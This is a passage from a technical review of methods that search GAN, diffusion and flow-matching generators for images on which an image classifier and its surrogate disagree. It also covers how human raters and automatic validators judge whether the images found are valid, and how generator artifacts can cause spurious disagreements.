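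The researchers also ran 17 other robust classifiers that were not used in the search. On average, these agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The design forces the four networks' figures to average 50%, so figures near 50% are not evidence that the networks classify no better than a coin flip on these images. The two targeted networks always favored opposite labels, and people had to pick one of those labels, so every answer matched exactly one network. The four published results, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, average exactly 50%. Two networks that matched human judgment on all but one image in a million would also average 50% if the search found only those rare exceptions.

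Reznik and colleagues answer part of this objection with a simulation. They generated artificial human answers that followed one of the four networks, with realistic variation between people. That network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own targeted images. The design therefore allows one network to do well, as long as the others score low enough to compensate, at about 38% on average. The experiment shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the other three, but not how often any of them departs from human judgment in general.

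The result for the 17 other classifiers is better evidence of a gap, because nothing in the design fixes it at 67.3%. But the researchers chose the images because they divided robust classifiers, and the 17 are also robust classifiers. They did not choose images that divided people, which would be far harder. The 14-point gap may therefore be larger than it would be on ordinary photographs. The researchers acknowledge that individual people might have similar blind spots that this method cannot find.

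The agreement among people also doesn't prove that the images were valid inputs. If a blurry shape has blue patches that look a little like feathers, everyone might choose "indigo bird" over "garbage truck" without believing that the picture shows a bird. They could even be certain of that choice because the other label is clearly worse. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shapes are ambiguous or hard to describe. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Golan and colleagues let people rate every class but told them that each image contained hints of at least one, which discouraged them from answering that they saw nothing. To measure validity, a study would have to offer "neither" as an ordinary answer.

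The blended class code is another concern. BigGAN is trained with one class per image, but every candidate in this search mixed two. The formula that turns the two scores into weights never gives one class the full weight, and one score would have to exceed the other by about 8.8 for its class to get 95% of the weight. Some of the images may therefore be half lion and half race car because of how the researchers used the generator. There is little reason to expect networks to agree on such hybrids, and few users will ever submit one. A useful control would fix the code to one class, search only the 128 noise values and count the remaining disagreements.

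In a test of a surrogate, every confirmed label disagreement counts, regardless of which model's label people agree with. The experiment is more relevant because it shows that this search works on large photograph classifiers without access to their gradients. CMA-ES would run the same way if a decision tree replaced one of the two networks.

The tester could also get more out of each run by saving every candidate on which the top labels differ, not just the final image. Each new surrogate needs its own search, because a fixed collection of old counterexamples could easily miss its peculiarities. The four networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made to separate other pairs of networks, which suggests that many of the disagreements came from peculiarities of the targeted networks.

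## Searching through a diffusion model

A GAN or VAE turns a latent vector into an image in one pass. A diffusion model takes a few dozen denoising steps, so the tester has to choose what to change. The search can adjust the starting noise, the text conditioning (the numbers that encode the prompt) or both, and score the finished image. It can also alter the unfinished image at every step to increase disagreement. Such searches have found disagreements that people can recognize and describe, and some of these also occur on real photographs. But most of the evidence is selected examples, so the success rate is largely unknown.

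### From starting noise to image

Some diffusion samplers add fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting noise gives a different image each time. A tester who changes the starting noise slightly then can't tell whether that change or the fresh noise raised the score. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) avoids this by running Stable Diffusion with DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness after the start.

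At step t, the denoising network takes the current noisy latent z_t and predicts the noise ε in it. DDIM subtracts this noise to estimate the finished latent, then adds a smaller amount of the same noise back:

clean estimate = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · (clean estimate) + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

The fixed number α_t is close to 0 when the latent is nearly all noise and approaches 1 as the image becomes clean.

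The prompt affects the image through ε. The network predicts the noise once with the conditioning C and once with the "null-text" ∅, which encodes an empty prompt. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε = ε_C + w · (ε_C − ε_∅)

Here w is the guidance scale. No step is random, so the starting noise, C and ∅ determine the finished image. The chain rule therefore gives the gradient of a disagreement score with respect to all three, as it does for the latent vector of a GAN.

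Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of the whole forward calculation, which here involves 50 passes through a large network (25 denoising steps with two predictions each). Augustin and colleagues could not fit all of these results in a graphics card's memory, so they used gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few of them, such as the latent at the start of each step. Working backward from the last step, the method reruns one step, computes its gradient, discards the details and moves to the step before. The gradient is still exact, but the computer has to run every step twice.

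### How DiG-IN searches for disagreement

The tester chooses a class y and decides which classifier, f, should recognize it and which, g, should not. The search then maximizes the difference in their confidence:

p_f(y) − p_g(y)

It works as follows:

1. Draw random starting noise and encode the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name.
2. Give each of the 25 denoising steps its own copy of the conditioning and the null-text, so that the search can change them separately.
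3. Run the steps and decode the result into a 512 × 512 image.
4. Take 16 random crops of the image, add a little noise to each, run both classifiers on them and average the scores.
5. Use the gradient to update the starting noise and all the copies with Adam.
6. Repeat from step 3 until there have been 15 updates.

The crops make it harder for the search to succeed with an adversarial pattern that works only at one exact position. They also lower the score of real disagreements that disappear when the image shifts slightly, so this search is poor at finding fragile differences between two models.

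Like most of the scores in the previous section, this one can rank an input where the two networks agree above one where they disagree. This hardly matters for the images that Augustin and colleagues published, because g's confidence in y is close to zero on them.

The step sizes suggest that the search works mainly by changing the conditioning. They are 0.025 for the conditioning and null-text but only 0.00025 for the starting noise. Adam usually moves each number by no more than about one step size per update, so in 15 updates an entry of the starting noise would change by less than about 0.004, which is small compared with the entries' standard deviation of 1. An entry of the conditioning could change by almost 0.4.

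Gradients also reduce the computation the search needs. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, each update takes about as much as generating four images, and the full search about as much as generating 60. The genetic search in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark could use up to 6,250 images per seed. However, DiG-IN needs gradients from both classifiers, so it can't test a decision-tree surrogate without modification.

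### Counting the variables

DiG-IN increases the number of dimensions to search, although people often describe latent search as a way to reduce it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, and DiG-IN optimizes a separate copy of this encoding for every denoising step.

| What the search can change | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Starting noise (64 × 64 × 4) | 16,384 |
| Conditioning (77 × 768, at 25 steps) | 1,478,400 |
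| Null-text (77 × 768, at 25 steps) | 1,478,400 |
| Total | 2,973,184 |
| Pixel values of a 512 × 512 color image, for comparison | 786,432 |

The search has almost four times as many variables as a pixel search. If all steps shared one copy of the conditioning and null-text, it would have 134,656 variables, about a sixth of the number of pixel values.

The generator still restricts the images because, whatever values the three million numbers take, its last step decodes the picture from a latent of 16,384 numbers. Around any one image, the search can therefore move in at most 16,384 of the 786,432 independent pixel directions. This removes much of the fine-grained noise that a pixel search could exploit, but 16,384 dimensions still allow many strange pictures.

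The objective for disagreement doesn't include a penalty for unusual noise or conditioning either. Realism depends on the diffusion model's tendency to produce natural images, an ordinary starting prompt and the small number of updates. A tester who runs the search for hundreds of updates would lose some of that protection and should add a penalty. The optimized conditioning also may not correspond to any sentence, so the tester has to look at the images to understand the disagreement.

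### What DiG-IN found

One search compared a standard small vision transformer, ViT-S, with a robust version trained to resist adversarial changes. For an image of a koala, the search raised the robust network's confidence from 0.79 to 0.86 and lowered the standard network's from 0.96 to 0.00. Across the eight images that Augustin and colleagues show, the standard network's confidence ended at 0.06 or lower and the robust network's between 0.66 and 0.92. The objects kept their shapes but became cartoon-like, with little texture. When the search favored the standard network instead, the images gained texture and their shapes changed considerably. Earlier studies had already found that robust networks rely more on shape, so this result is mainly evidence that the method can recover a known difference.

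Augustin and colleagues next compared a CLIP classifier with ConvNeXt-B, a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP matches images with text, so it can classify a photograph without further training ("zero-shot") by choosing the class name that fits best. The search found pictures that match only part of a class name, or match all its words in the wrong sense. CLIP labeled a waffle as a "waffle iron", a stone bridge as a "steel arch bridge", a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" against a starry background as a "space bar".

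The researchers searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, for real pictures of the same things to check whether these disagreements depended on the generator. For two images of each kind, the table gives CLIP's confidence in the named class, followed by ConvNeXt's.

| Class | Generated images | Search text, after "an image of" | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | 1.00 / 0.01 and 1.00 / 0.00 | a waffle | 1.00 / 0.18 and 1.00 / 0.02 |
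| Steel arch bridge | 1.00 / 0.00 and 1.00 / 0.00 | an arch bridge | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 |
| Wooden spoon | 0.98 / 0.00 and 0.92 / 0.04 | a spoon on a wooden table | 0.94 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.07 |
| Space bar | 1.00 / 0.00 and 0.99 / 0.00 | a bar in space | 0.81 / 0.00 and 0.40 / 0.00 |

This is strong evidence that the disagreements are not just artifacts, even though Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP text encoder and might share some of the classifier's errors. The evidence is better for some classes than for others. Many real images of bridges and spoons confirmed the pattern. ConvNeXt also classified some kinds of waffle as waffle irons with high confidence, but only a few real images fitted the "space bar" pattern.

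A tester could also have noticed the bridge error without a generator, in an ordinary table of errors. CLIP labels 7 of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges. The waffle example is a better argument for generating images, because ImageNet has no class for waffles and an ordinary test would not deliberately include them.

When the researchers replaced ConvNeXt with a vision transformer, the search found much the same errors, so these images show faults in CLIP more than anything specific to the pair. A surrogate that closely copies its source network would share many of its faults, so a search for disagreements between them is less likely to find images that mainly show the faults of one network.

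The comparison between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B is closer to that situation, because both networks were built for the same ImageNet classes. The differences were subtler:

- Only ConvNeXt recognized colorful shower curtains, and only ViT recognized gray ones.
- ViT labeled a close-up of a cat's face with large green eyes "tabby cat", while ConvNeXt gave that label to a more distant cat whose eyes were not visible.
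- ConvNeXt labeled empty wine glasses "goblet", and ViT labeled them "red wine".

Each of these is a guess based on very few images. For instance, the two curtain pictures differ in more than color, so color may not be what matters. A tester could collect a hundred real photographs of gray curtains and a hundred of colorful ones, and count the disagreements in each set.

DiG-IN does not report how many searches failed or how much time and memory each one took. It therefore shows that a diffusion search can find informative disagreements, but not how often a tester should expect it to.

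The search also depends on what Stable Diffusion can draw. In a related experiment, the researchers tried to turn a photograph into one of a Clumber, a breed of spaniel. Stable Diffusion did not associate the name with a dog and produced a person. The optimization failed to correct this.

### Searching between a teacher and its student

*Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfiG, which applies DiG-IN's approach to a large teacher network and the small student distilled from it. In one experiment, the networks labeled celebrity photographs as male or female, but the student's training data contained only young blond women and older men who were not blond. The student learned to rely partly on hair color and age.

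The two networks disagreed on 2,351 real test photographs, and 96% of these showed groups missing from the student's training data, such as blond men. In a similar experiment with birds, 94% of the 828 disagreements were on images from missing groups, although those groups made up only half of the test set. These results support the earlier concern about night scenes missing from a surrogate's training data.

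ConfiG starts from a real training photograph. It first finds starting noise and null-text that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph. Then it edits the prompt to change the class, for example from woman to man, while keeping most of the layout. Finally, it searches for an image that the teacher assigns to the new class and the student does not. With f as the teacher and g as the student, it minimizes

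p_g(y)² + (1 − p_f(y))²

plus a penalty for unwanted changes to the original picture. Without the squares, this would be equivalent to DiG-IN's objective. Popp and colleagues added them because the student was often so confident at the start that its gradient was tiny. If both networks give y a probability of 0.95, the squared loss is 19 times as sensitive to the student's probability as to the teacher's, so the search concentrates on the student. One result was a young blond man whom the student labeled female.

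To see which part of the method mattered, the researchers retrained students on images made with the search alone, the class edit alone, or both. The table gives the students' percent accuracy on real test images. For faces and birds, the figure is for the group where the student did worst.

| Images added to the training data | Faces | Birds | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 13.0 | 37.7 |
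| Search only | 71.1 | 21.6 | 39.4 |
| Class edit only | 87.0 | 33.2 | 44.1 |
| Both | 88.2 | 39.5 | 58.7 |

The class edit, which uses neither network, helped more than the search alone. On faces, adding the search to the edit made almost no difference, perhaps because changing a blond woman into a man already produces the missing group. On the sports photographs, the two together clearly helped more than either alone. Accuracy after retraining measures a search only indirectly, but these results suggest that the starting image matters a lot. A tester should probably run both models on simple edits before optimizing anything.

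The search also takes a lot of computation. Popp and colleagues let Diff-Mix, a simpler editing method, produce 28 images for every one from ConfiG so that both methods used the same amount of computation. They report that ConfiG also works with a diffusion model that needs only one step per image, which would remove most of the repeated denoising.

ConfiG searches for disagreement in only one direction, because it assumes that the teacher is right. A tester who wants to know how a surrogate differs from its source network should also run the search with the two models swapped. Otherwise the search will miss classes that the surrogate recognizes too readily.

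### Guidance during sampling

Optimization runs the whole denoising process again for each update. Guidance runs it once and corrects the image along the way. After each ordinary denoising step, the program moves the unfinished image x a little in the direction that lowers a loss L:

x_{t−1} = denoise(x_t) − γ · ∇L

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used this method to make handwritten digits on which two classifiers disagree. They used the two-target loss from the previous section, which might push one classifier toward 3 and the other toward 7. They ran 50 steps with γ set to 0.1.

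In this version, the gradient passes through the classifiers but not through the chain of denoising steps, so the tester doesn't need checkpointing. But the classifiers must label unfinished, noisy images, which may not have been in their training data. The tester can run them on DDIM's estimate of the clean image instead, but that estimate is usually blurry in the early steps. Guidance also doesn't correct earlier steps based on the finished image, so the tester has to check the labels at the end and discard the failures.

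Wei and colleagues tested whether such images also divide people. They combined images from this method with others designed to make a single classifier uncertain, and collected 116,715 judgments of 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. An image counted as a full success if each digit also received at least 10% of the answers. This threshold was easy to meet because each image received only about six answers, so one answer for the other digit was enough. Participants had to name a digit, so their answers don't show how many images were valid. The answers also don't show how often the two classifiers disagreed on the finished images.

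The closest thing to a direct comparison of guidance and optimization comes from work on counterfactual explanations for a single classifier. Augustin and colleagues compared their optimized images with those from DVCE, an earlier method that guides each denoising step. People rated 76% of the optimized images and 40% of the DVCE images as realistic. They preferred the optimized image in 59.5% of cases and the DVCE image in 18.1%. But the two methods used different diffusion models, which could explain part of the gap.

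For a surrogate test, guidance seems better suited to producing many varied candidates with little compute. Optimization makes more sense when the tester wants a clear example for a particular class and can run several rounds to improve it.

### Flow matching without classifier gradients

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only a classifier's labels. The method produces counterfactual explanations for one model, but it could be adapted to two, such as a source network and a decision tree.

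LeapFactual starts with an existing generator, such as a VAE or GAN, and a collection of its latent vectors, each paired with the classifier's label for the corresponding image. It trains a flow-matching model to turn random noise into latent vectors of a requested class. To turn an 8 into a 6, it runs the flow backward with the label "8", which removes most of what makes the image an 8 and leaves features such as slant and thickness. It then runs the flow forward with the label "6", which adds what makes an image a 6.

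One full trip each way would replace the class completely and could change the image more than necessary. LeapFactual instead takes many partial trips, called leaps, and checks the label after each one. It can stop when the label changes or continue until the image is a clearer example of the new class.

On a version of MNIST, 98.7% of the resulting images received the requested label, compared with 82.8% for gradient search through the same VAE. Cao and colleagues also trained a flow on 20,000 faces from StyleGAN3, using CLIP to label them as smiling or not. The share of test images that received the requested label was 70.6% with 5 leaps and 99.3% with 20.

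To compare a surrogate with its source network, a tester could train the flow on the source network's labels and start from an image that both models label A. The program would leap toward B and run both models after each leap. If their labels change at different points, every image between those points is a counterexample. If both labels change during the same leap, the tester can go back and take smaller leaps. The program should continue until both models output B or it reaches a limit, because a surrogate that relies on the wrong feature may never change its label.

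The same flow would work for every surrogate of that source network, since its training used only the source network's labels. But it would explore only the differences between the source network's classes. If the surrogate changes its label when the background changes, and the flow doesn't change backgrounds, the search could miss this.

The tester could also train the flow on pairs of labels, then request images that the source network labels A and the surrogate labels B. This would require examples of such disagreements from the start. If the models agree on 98% of 20,000 generated images, the flow has only 400 disagreements to learn from. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of different labels, so each pair would have fewer than five examples on average.

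Neither version is yet a practical way to search a large diffusion model. Cao and colleagues warn that training the flow takes much more computation in latent spaces of that size. A tester with a decision-tree surrogate would therefore do better to try the method on a VAE or GAN first.

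## Checking that the inputs found are valid

Generators can produce invalid images, and a search for disagreement tends to return a larger share of them than random sampling does. Automatic validators can remove some, but in one large comparison with human judgment, two validators missed every invalid image from the tools that search through a generator. Testers should therefore have people check a random sample of the images the search returns. The checkers need to judge only whether each image is valid, not what the right answer for it is, because a disagreement between a surrogate and its source network counts whichever of them is right.

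### Why a search returns invalid images

Suppose that 100 of a generator's 10,000 random images are invalid. Suppose also that the surrogate and its source network disagree on half of the invalid images, because training did not make them agree there, and on 1% of the valid ones. That gives 50 invalid disagreements and 99 valid ones, so keeping only the disagreements raises the invalid share from 1% to 34%. A search that also optimizes for larger disagreements will usually raise it further.

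*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that searching a good generator's latent space can produce invalid images. The researchers trained one StyleGAN2 on house numbers and another on celebrity faces, and random samples from both were almost indistinguishable from real images. But when they searched the same latent spaces for images that would fool a detector, some of the results looked like noise. Every latent vector had the same fixed length, so limiting length would not have prevented this, and the researchers found no way to suppress it.

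### Domain, class and use

Researchers use "validity" in several senses, as the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if someone who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will label it as an animal. An obviously edited photograph of a dog can be valid, because people still recognize the dog.

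The true class of an image isn't needed to count a disagreement, because the surrogate's output is compared with the source network's. If the network labels an image 7 and the surrogate labels it 9, the surrogate has failed to match it, even if people see a 1. The image still has to be valid if the test is about ordinary digits.

A true label is needed only to determine which model erred, which can be useful. For example, if people see a 9 and only the surrogate classifies it as a 9, someone who reads the surrogate to understand the network would wrongly conclude that the network handles such digits correctly.

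A valid image may still be unlikely to occur in use. Raters can't judge how likely it is by looking at it, so the tester has to compare it with a record of the inputs the system receives. A valid image that almost never occurs is still a counterexample, but it affects few users.

### Five tools and 220 human judges

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools that search for images a single classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. SINVAD changes a latent vector, and Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of a generator's first layers. DeepJanus, which they call model-based, converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves the control points of its curves, and turns the result back into pixels.

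Each tool produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, always starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet pictures starting from pizzas. The researchers left DeepJanus out because they had no suitable model for drawing pizzas. They recruited 220 people online and showed each image to two of them, who each chose a class or answered that the image was outside the domain. The researchers discarded images if the two people disagreed about whether they were valid.

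The first number in each cell is the percentage of the remaining images that people judged valid. The second is the percentage of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Tool | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
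| Feature Perturbations | Generator's first layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Vector drawing | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

Raw-input search did well on validity when its changes were small. DLFuzz barely altered its starting images, so people could still read them, but DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some digits almost completely white or black.

A surrogate test can use more of the generated images than a test of one classifier can. People judged 67 of SINVAD's house-number images valid, but only about 6 of those still showed a 5. A test of one classifier has to discard the other 61 or so, because the classifier's changed answer may be correct. A surrogate test could keep any of the 67 on which the surrogate and its source network disagreed.

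SINVAD did much worse on ImageNet, where it searched BigGAN. Riccio and Tonella suggest that this is because SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. However, there were only 20 images per tool, all starting from one class.

An image can be valid but unlikely in use. DeepJanus's house numbers, for example, were plain black-and-white outlines, whereas the dataset contains color photographs. People agreed on 76 of the outlines and recognized 46 of those, but a camera pointed at a street would hardly ever produce such a picture.

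### How automatic validators compared with people

Riccio and Tonella ran two automatic validators on the same images. Both use a VAE trained on the classifier's training data and reject images that the VAE reconstructs poorly. DAIV, which Dola and colleagues developed, sets its cutoff using a second dataset that should count as invalid. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on training images, so it needs no second dataset. The tester chooses what share of ordinary images SelfOracle should reject, and Riccio and Tonella chose 1 in 10,000.

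They report that the validators matched human judgment 78% of the time, which they call a good match. But most of the images were valid, so accepting every image would have scored about 88%, averaged the same way.

The results for the two tools that search through a generator are worse than the average suggests. Raters agreed on 369 of these tools' images and judged 26 of them invalid. Both validators accepted all 26. SelfOracle accepted all 369 images, so its accuracy on them was 93%. DAIV rejected 11 images, all of which the raters had judged valid.

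The validators made the opposite mistake on images with unfamiliar backgrounds or styles. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits on which raters agreed, although people accepted every one. Real MNIST digits have a plain black background, and slight noise in it raised the reconstruction error. On DeepXplore's digits, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected. Dola and colleagues had earlier used DAIV to find that 42% of the images from three pixel-based tools were invalid, so human judges might have given a very different figure.

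According to Riccio and Tonella, both kinds of mistake happen because the validators check whether an image has the low-level features of the training data, while people check whether it makes sense. The VAEs trained on ImageNet had learned so many textures and edges that they could reconstruct almost any image, including ones that people said showed no real object.

### Density, discriminators and nearest images

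A validator built from the search's own generator is especially unreliable. In the earlier worked example, the generator produced a slightly tilted plane, and the search ended at a false counterexample, (2, 0, 0.2). Suppose a validator measures how far an input is from the closest one the generator can produce. That distance is zero for the false counterexample and about 0.2 for the real input (2, 0, 0), so any cutoff that rejected the false counterexample would also reject the real input.

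Training a separate VAE on the same data removes some of this overlap, but the two models may still have learned the same mistakes. A probability from a generative model also doesn't always help to check validity. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs. They chose MNIST and house numbers for their study partly because models trained on those datasets don't have this problem.

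A GAN's discriminator is a convenient validator because it comes with the generator. If it were perfect, its output D(x), the probability that image x is real, would also show how common x is among real images compared with generated ones:

(frequency among real images) / (frequency among generated images) = D(x) / (1 − D(x))

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) uses a discriminator to discard poor images and shows that, under strict assumptions, the remaining images follow the real distribution exactly. These assumptions do not hold in practice. The generator was trained to fool the same discriminator, so its remaining errors are likely to be ones the discriminator misses. The discriminator was also trained on random samples, which include few images from the unusual latent vectors that a search reaches.

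DiffGAN filters inputs partly by their similarity to the nearest real image. This filter doesn't depend on a generative model, but it rejects any image unlike those the tester already has. In a related check, Merabishvili and colleagues required each altered image to stay very similar to the generated image it came from. They also required the classifier to be confident about the starting image. Without truncation, people accepted only 13 of the 25 screened CIFAR-10 images they reviewed.

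All of these validators can discard the inputs that a tester most wants. A VAE trained only on daylight scenes will probably reconstruct a real night scene badly, and the surrogate is also least constrained on such scenes. Before using a validator, the tester should run it on real images of rare kinds. If it rejects 1% of daylight photographs and 40% of night ones, it will discard many of the night scenes that the search was meant to find.

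If the search score includes a validator's rating, as earlier sections recommended for realism, that rating can't also serve as an independent check, because the search may have found inputs that the validator misjudges. Yoon and colleagues tested how far a search can exploit such errors in detectors meant to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from other images. They measured the chance that a detector rates a random house number as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 photograph. For the 11 better detectors, this chance was between 93% and nearly 100% on real house numbers. On generated house numbers optimized to fool each detector, it fell below 70% for all but one.

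However, detectors built on different principles often caught each other's worst cases, so a tester can use one validator during the search and a different kind afterwards.

### Vision-language models and mixed checks

Newer tools check images with a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. *SafeFix* (2025) keeps a generated image only if the model confirms both the object's class and the attributes the image was supposed to have. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses such a model to relabel images whose class has changed. Both methods check an image's class, which a density score can't do. But if the vision-language model and the source network share an image encoder, they may make mistakes on the same images, so the tester should first compare the vision-language model's answers with people's on a few hundred images.

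Another approach is to have people check only the uncertain cases. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) compared each altered image with its original using 13 measures. They trained a simple classifier on the results and sent an image to a person when the classifier's confidence was low. Even without these human checks, combining the 13 measures was more accurate than using either of two single measures, one of which was a VAE's reconstruction error.

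On photographs of power-grid equipment with added fog, rain or snow, the full method reached 96% accuracy with people labeling 19.5% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the same accuracy required people to label 48.8%. Both results come from the best of 720 configurations. Human labels count as correct by definition, so the classifier was wrong on about 5% of the power-grid images it judged alone and about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images.

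The method needs an original image for comparison, which is available when a search starts from an encoded real photograph but not when it starts from a random latent vector. The study used power-grid photographs with weather added by a diffusion model and CIFAR-10 images altered with an ordinary editing library. None of these images came from a search, and the method might do worse on images optimized for disagreement.

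### A protocol for human checks

The studies above suggest a procedure:

1. Draw a random sample from all the counterexamples. Choosing the clearest or most striking ones would inflate the valid share.
2. Mix in unoptimized images from the same generator and real images, in random order, without showing either model's output.
3. Ask which class each image shows, and offer "outside the domain" as an ordinary answer. The two-label experiment on ImageNet classifiers lacked this option, so it could not measure validity.
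4. Show each image to at least three people, and include a few obvious images to catch careless answers.
5. Decide how to treat ties before looking at any results.

Having people judge real images and unoptimized generated images alongside the counterexamples helps to show why counterexamples are rejected. If people accept 97% of the real images, 90% of the unoptimized ones and 60% of the counterexamples, the generator accounts for 7 points of the drop and selecting for disagreement accounts for the other 30. If they accept only 75% of the real images, the images may be too small or blurry to judge.

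Raters need clear criteria and sometimes expertise. Ghobari and colleagues trained two raters for about three hours. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.69, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% of images on which the raters disagreed. The raters could spot distorted pictures but couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked, so engineers at the partner company had to review every image the raters had passed.

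How a study counts images on which its two raters disagree can change the validity rate more than the choice of generator does. For SINVAD's 20 ImageNet images, both raters accepted 6, both rejected 4, and they disagreed on 10. Excluding the disagreements gives the published 60%, counting them as invalid gives 30%, and counting them as valid gives 80%. Maryam and colleagues also describe excluding disagreements, but they divide by all the misclassified images, so each disagreement lowers their rate, and the two studies' rates are not directly comparable. With three raters, there is always a majority on whether an image is valid, although the raters may still name three different classes.

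### Estimating the valid share

Suppose raters judge a random sample of 200 counterexamples and a majority accepts 120. The estimated valid share is 120/200 = 60%. Its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 53% to 67%. If the search saved 5,000 counterexamples in all, roughly 2,700 to 3,300 of them are valid.

This calculation treats the 200 images as independent. If they came from only 20 searches that each produced ten near-copies, the sample would be equivalent to about 20 independent images, and the interval would widen to about 39% to 81%. The tester should remove near-copies before sampling or sample from many searches. The interval also doesn't account for differences between raters. The three experts who judged images for Aghababaeyan and colleagues agreed well but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.70),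 so another group of raters might have accepted a different share.

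## Telling real disagreement from the generator's errors

A generated image can pass every validity check and still cause a disagreement that would not occur on a real photograph, because the generator may leave a pattern that people overlook but one of the models reacts to. A generator can also hide disagreements by failing to produce the images on which they occur. A tester can measure how much disagreement the generator adds by running both models on real images and on the generator's reconstructions of them. The best evidence that a particular counterexample reflects a real disagreement is a matching real image on which the models also disagree.

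### The traces generators leave

Most image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it layer by layer. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes earlier research showing that both common ways of enlarging the grid can distort the frequency spectrum of a GAN's images. The spectrum is how strongly an image varies at each scale, from broad shapes (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies).

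Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, found traces of this kind in images from newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3. They filtered out most of the visible content and averaged the spectra of many images. Sharp peaks remained at regularly spaced frequencies, typically those of patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. A simple detector that measured only the energy at these frequencies flagged every image from Flux 1.1 Pro but missed about 70% or more of those from Starry AI.

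*S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that diffusion models lack the clusters of high-frequency energy typical of GANs. The two studies processed their images differently, so the traces of diffusion models may be fainter rather than absent.

Neural networks can learn to tell generated images from real ones with over 98% accuracy on whole images and over 90% on small patches, according to *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025). The patch result suggests that much of the difference lies in local texture rather than in what the picture shows.

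In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) compared real images with generated ones that had nearly the same content. They had a vision-language model describe each of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the descriptions to four recent generators. A network could still separate the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly.

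Some of these traces come from the decoder alone. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 real images through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model (the type that includes Stable Diffusion) without the denoising steps. The reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals, but a network trained to tell them apart could also detect images that later diffusion models had generated from text.

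Rajan and colleagues also found that a detector can mistake resizing for a trace of the generator. An earlier detector was trained on generated images of 256 × 256 pixels and on real images that were mostly larger. It partly learned to recognize resizing, and its answer changed when the same image was saved at a different size. A tester comparing disagreement on real and generated images should therefore give both sets the same size, file format and preprocessing.

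### When two models react differently

A trace creates a disagreement only if it affects the two models differently. Mandelli and colleagues found such a difference among detectors of generated images when they erased the regular peaks from the spectra of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. One detector flagged all of the original images but missed 80% to 89% of the edited ones, depending on which peaks were erased. Another detector's results changed by no more than 2%. These detectors were trained specifically to find generator traces, so the gap between two ordinary classifiers should usually be smaller.

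Ordinary classifiers often classify generated images accurately. *GenSyn10* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on new images from recent generators, and the best classifier reached 96.86% accuracy even though the textures were smoother than in real images.

Some classifiers are more sensitive than others to the changes a diffusion model introduces. *ImageNet-E* (2023) measured how much accuracy classifiers lost when a diffusion model added noise to real animal photographs and then removed it. Fourteen standard ImageNet classifiers lost between 0.69 and 2.11 percentage points, while a zero-shot CLIP classifier lost 4.88. The procedure kept restoring the animal from the original photograph, so these losses probably come mostly from small changes in the background.

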